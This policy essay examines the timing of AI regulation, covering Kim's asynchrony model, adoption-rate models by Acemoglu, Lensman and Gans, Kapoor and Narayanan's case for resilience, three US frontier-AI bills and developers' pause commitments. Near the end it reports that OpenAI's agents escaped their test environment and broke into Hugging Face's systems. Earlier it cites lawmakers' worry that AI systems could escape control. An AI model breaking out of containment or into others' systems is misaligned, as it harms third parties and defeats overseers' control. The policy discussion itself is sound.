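Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, compared the value of shortening that period with the value of starting earlier. The Socio-Institutional Asynchrony Model treats the spread of a technology and the spread of its rules as two S-shaped curves, each rising from 0 to 1:

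S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − 1)))

I(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−n(t − L − D/2)))

Here t is the number of years since ChatGPT's release, S is how far the technology has spread and I is how much of it the rules cover. The other variables are:

- **L**, the lag before the rules start to take hold, which Kim defines as the time to 10% coverage.
- **D**, the time that coverage then takes to go from 10% to 90%.
- **n**, the speed of the institutional curve, equal to 2 ln 9 / D.
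- **k**, the speed of the technology curve. Kim sets it at 1.386, based on an estimate that the computing power used in training doubles every six months.

The "social burden" is the area between the curves wherever technology is ahead:

H = ∫ max(S(t) − I(t), 0) dt

For the EU, Kim sets L at 1.67 years, the time from ChatGPT's release to the AI Act's entry into force, and D at two years. Cutting a year from L reduces the burden by 64.2%, compared with 30.3% for a year cut from D. Kim concludes that governments should start early, with guidelines if necessary, rather than wait for a perfect law.

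The roughly two-to-one advantage comes mostly from how the model defines the midpoint of the institutional curve, L + D/2. Cutting a year from L moves the midpoint a year earlier, while cutting a year from D moves it six months earlier. The definition fits if companies come under the rules gradually, but many legal duties begin on a single day. If coverage instead jumps from zero to complete at L + D, cutting a year from either one reduces the burden by about 38%.

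The label "timing" is also misleading. L measures how long legislators took to finish the AI Act after ChatGPT came out, not how late they started, since the Commission had proposed the Act 19 months before ChatGPT's release. Faster bargaining would shorten L as much as an earlier start would.

A bigger problem is that the technology curve rises much faster than businesses have adopted AI. It reaches 50% one year after ChatGPT's release and 94% after three years, in November 2025. The Census Bureau's survey found that only about 10% of American businesses were using AI to produce goods or services around that time. Kim assumes that growth in computing power carries over directly to society, and calls this a scenario of maximum pressure.

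The burden also counts only missing rules, so a bad rule adds nothing to it, and neither does a rule that arrives before anybody needs it. If the EU had finished the AI Act a year earlier, it would have had less time to work out duties for general-purpose models. Kim presents the percentages as illustrations of a structure, not predictions, and they don't justify moving money from enforcement to drafting.

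### Does waiting produce knowledge?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2023) models how quickly a society should adopt a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to be dangerous. Once a sector has adopted it, switching back may be impossible. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe, so the best policy in the model is to adopt slowly at first and then accelerate. If the possible damage is proportional to the productivity gains, a faster-improving technology calls for slower adoption, because there is more to lose if it proves dangerous. Unregulated firms adopt too quickly because they don't bear all the damage.

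In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans changes the assumption about how regulators learn of harms. If they learn only by watching people use AI, delaying adoption postpones that knowledge along with the benefits. Gans finds that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two assumptions interact. Suppose a technology brings benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, with a one-in-five chance that it also causes harm worth 40 a year, so on average it is worth 2 a year. People stop using it if they discover that it is harmful and are able to stop.

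| How people learn about the harm | Can it be withdrawn? | Value if released now | Value if released after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of research, without any use | Yes | 74 | 72 |
| One year of research, without any use | No | 20 | 72 |
| One year of use | Yes | 74 | 66 |
| One year of use | No | 20 | 18 |

Waiting is better in only one row, where research can reveal the harm and nobody can undo a release, as with an open-weight model whose dangers laboratories can test. For a hosted model, releasing is slightly better even when research can reveal the harm. If the possible harm were 60 a year instead of 40, waiting would be better there too.

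A small trial can be better than either choice for an open-weight model. Suppose a developer offers it as a hosted service to 1% of users for a year, and this is enough to reveal the harm. Releasing the weights only if the trial goes well gives a value of about 72, compared with 20 for releasing them immediately. But a trial with selected customers won't show what criminals would do with the model, and it may miss harms that appear only when millions of people use it.

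The example assumes that institutions act on what they learn after a year, which is too optimistic. If they took seven years, about as long as Congress took to ban sexual deepfakes, the value of releasing a hosted model now would fall from 74 to 38. Gans's argument for learning by use therefore depends on how fast institutions respond as well as how fast they learn.

### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan think restricting releases is mostly the wrong way to deal with misuse. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that AI's unpredictable abilities justify "extraordinary" regulation. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people before harm has occurred, burdens someone other than the wrongdoer, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

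They mainly argue that restrictions would have to keep escalating. Restricting the best closed models would delay access by a few months at most, because open-weight models are close behind. A government that wants more time has to restrict open weights as well, then access to hosted models, and perhaps even the movement of researchers. Like Toner, they doubt that methods designed for nuclear weapons would work for AI. A breakthrough that made training cheaper could make these restrictions ineffective, and a society that had relied on them would be unprepared.

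They would rather spend the effort on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Their proposals include paying researchers to report flaws in software that hospitals and schools use, and tracking access to dangerous materials. They point out that for years, automated tools have found software flaws faster than any person could. These tools were free to everyone, and defenders gained more from them because they knew their own systems better. In the 1990s, by contrast, the American government restricted exports of encryption software, then relaxed its rules, and encryption now protects online banking.

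Kapoor and Narayanan are open to some delays. They think testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access might help in the short run.

The main difficulty with resilience is that it depends on slow institutions. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and they call the American government's record on it "underwhelming". Closing one model's download page is much simpler than securing thousands of hospitals. Resilience also shifts costs from AI companies to those hospitals and to taxpayers, which may be fair for a technology that benefits everyone but is harder to defend when a few companies earn most of the profit.

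Another reply is that resilience to misuse may not help if AI systems escape control. A criminal planning a biological attack has to obtain materials and equipment, so defenders can intervene at those steps. The lead sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI worry instead that companies will build highly capable systems before they know how to control them. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they argue that coordinated efforts to pace development are "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent such a catastrophe. Kapoor and Narayanan's examples all involve misuse, so they don't address this argument.

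A government can speed up its institutions and slow releases at the same time, since delay is more useful when defenders use the extra time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one AI developer's plan for the US federal government, which included a stronger CAISI to evaluate models and a resilience strategy covering biodefence and cybersecurity.

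### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI, the most advanced AI, but none is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main control on releases |
|---|---|---|
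| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Government approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government evaluators inside companies | Federal safety standards and a power to block models that seem too dangerous |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one that has a Republican sponsor and the only one that directly limits the pace of development. CAISI could require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources used in development. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

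The proposal uses several of the methods above, including delegated rules and standing technical staff. Jacobs says it is "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But most of its measures would start only after 18 months. At doubling times of 110 to 130 days, the software time horizon would double four or five times in that period. If Congress also spent 335 days on the bill, as it did on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, most of the measures would start in about May 2029.

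Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, so the government could act during the wait. But officials would have to use this power, their strongest, before they had the standards and evaluators that should inform it. These orders are the most extraordinary part of the bill on Kapoor and Narayanan's scale, and the most ordinary parts would come last.

Some of the 18 months may be unavoidable, since the government would have to hire evaluators and agree on standards. But the sponsors could stagger the duties, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act did. Simple duties, such as reporting serious incidents, could start early, leaving only the technical standards for later.

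A limit on capability growth would be hard to enforce. METR's two sets of tasks gave different doubling times for mostly the same models, so a company could be within the limit on one and over it on the other. Limits on computing power would be easier to check, but developers can increase capability without using more of it. The FRONTIER Act faces a similar problem, because the version Trahan introduced in July covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). Its additional duties depend on how much a company spends on AI, so they cover large companies but could miss a small one with a dangerous model.

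The three proposals, unlike the June draft, would not override stronger state laws. This may speed up regulation, since states can act while Congress negotiates, as Virginia did on sexual deepfakes.

Anthropic drafted its own bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

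### What developers have said about pausing

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set capability levels and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reports that a more flexible approach replaced the fixed trigger, and that one executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This reasoning has some merit, because if one company stops while its rivals continue, the dangerous capability may arrive at almost the same time, from a less careful company. But the policy had been useful because it constrained Anthropic,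 and competition is the pressure that such a promise has to withstand.

A company can change its own rules much more easily than Congress can change a law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July 2026. That is impressive as adaptive regulation, but nobody outside the company had to approve them.

Developers have since asked for ways to slow down together. On 4 June, Anthropic wrote that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development so that society and safety research could keep up, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Fortune (2026) reports that they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief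 scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask it to slow development yet.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company may prefer that all of them slow down but loses out if it slows down alone. A joint slowdown would give institutions more time than a pause by one company, because open-weight equivalents would probably arrive later too if their makers took part.

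Companies can still pause alone for short periods. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also quotes Pachocki as saying that no laboratory could "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the following month.

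The state lawmakers who signed the September letter want the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework immediately, without waiting for Congress. That could avoid a wait of years for legislation, but an agreement among competitors to hold back products might break competition law, so the companies would probably need the government's permission first. Without independent inspection, they would also have to trust one another to keep the agreement.
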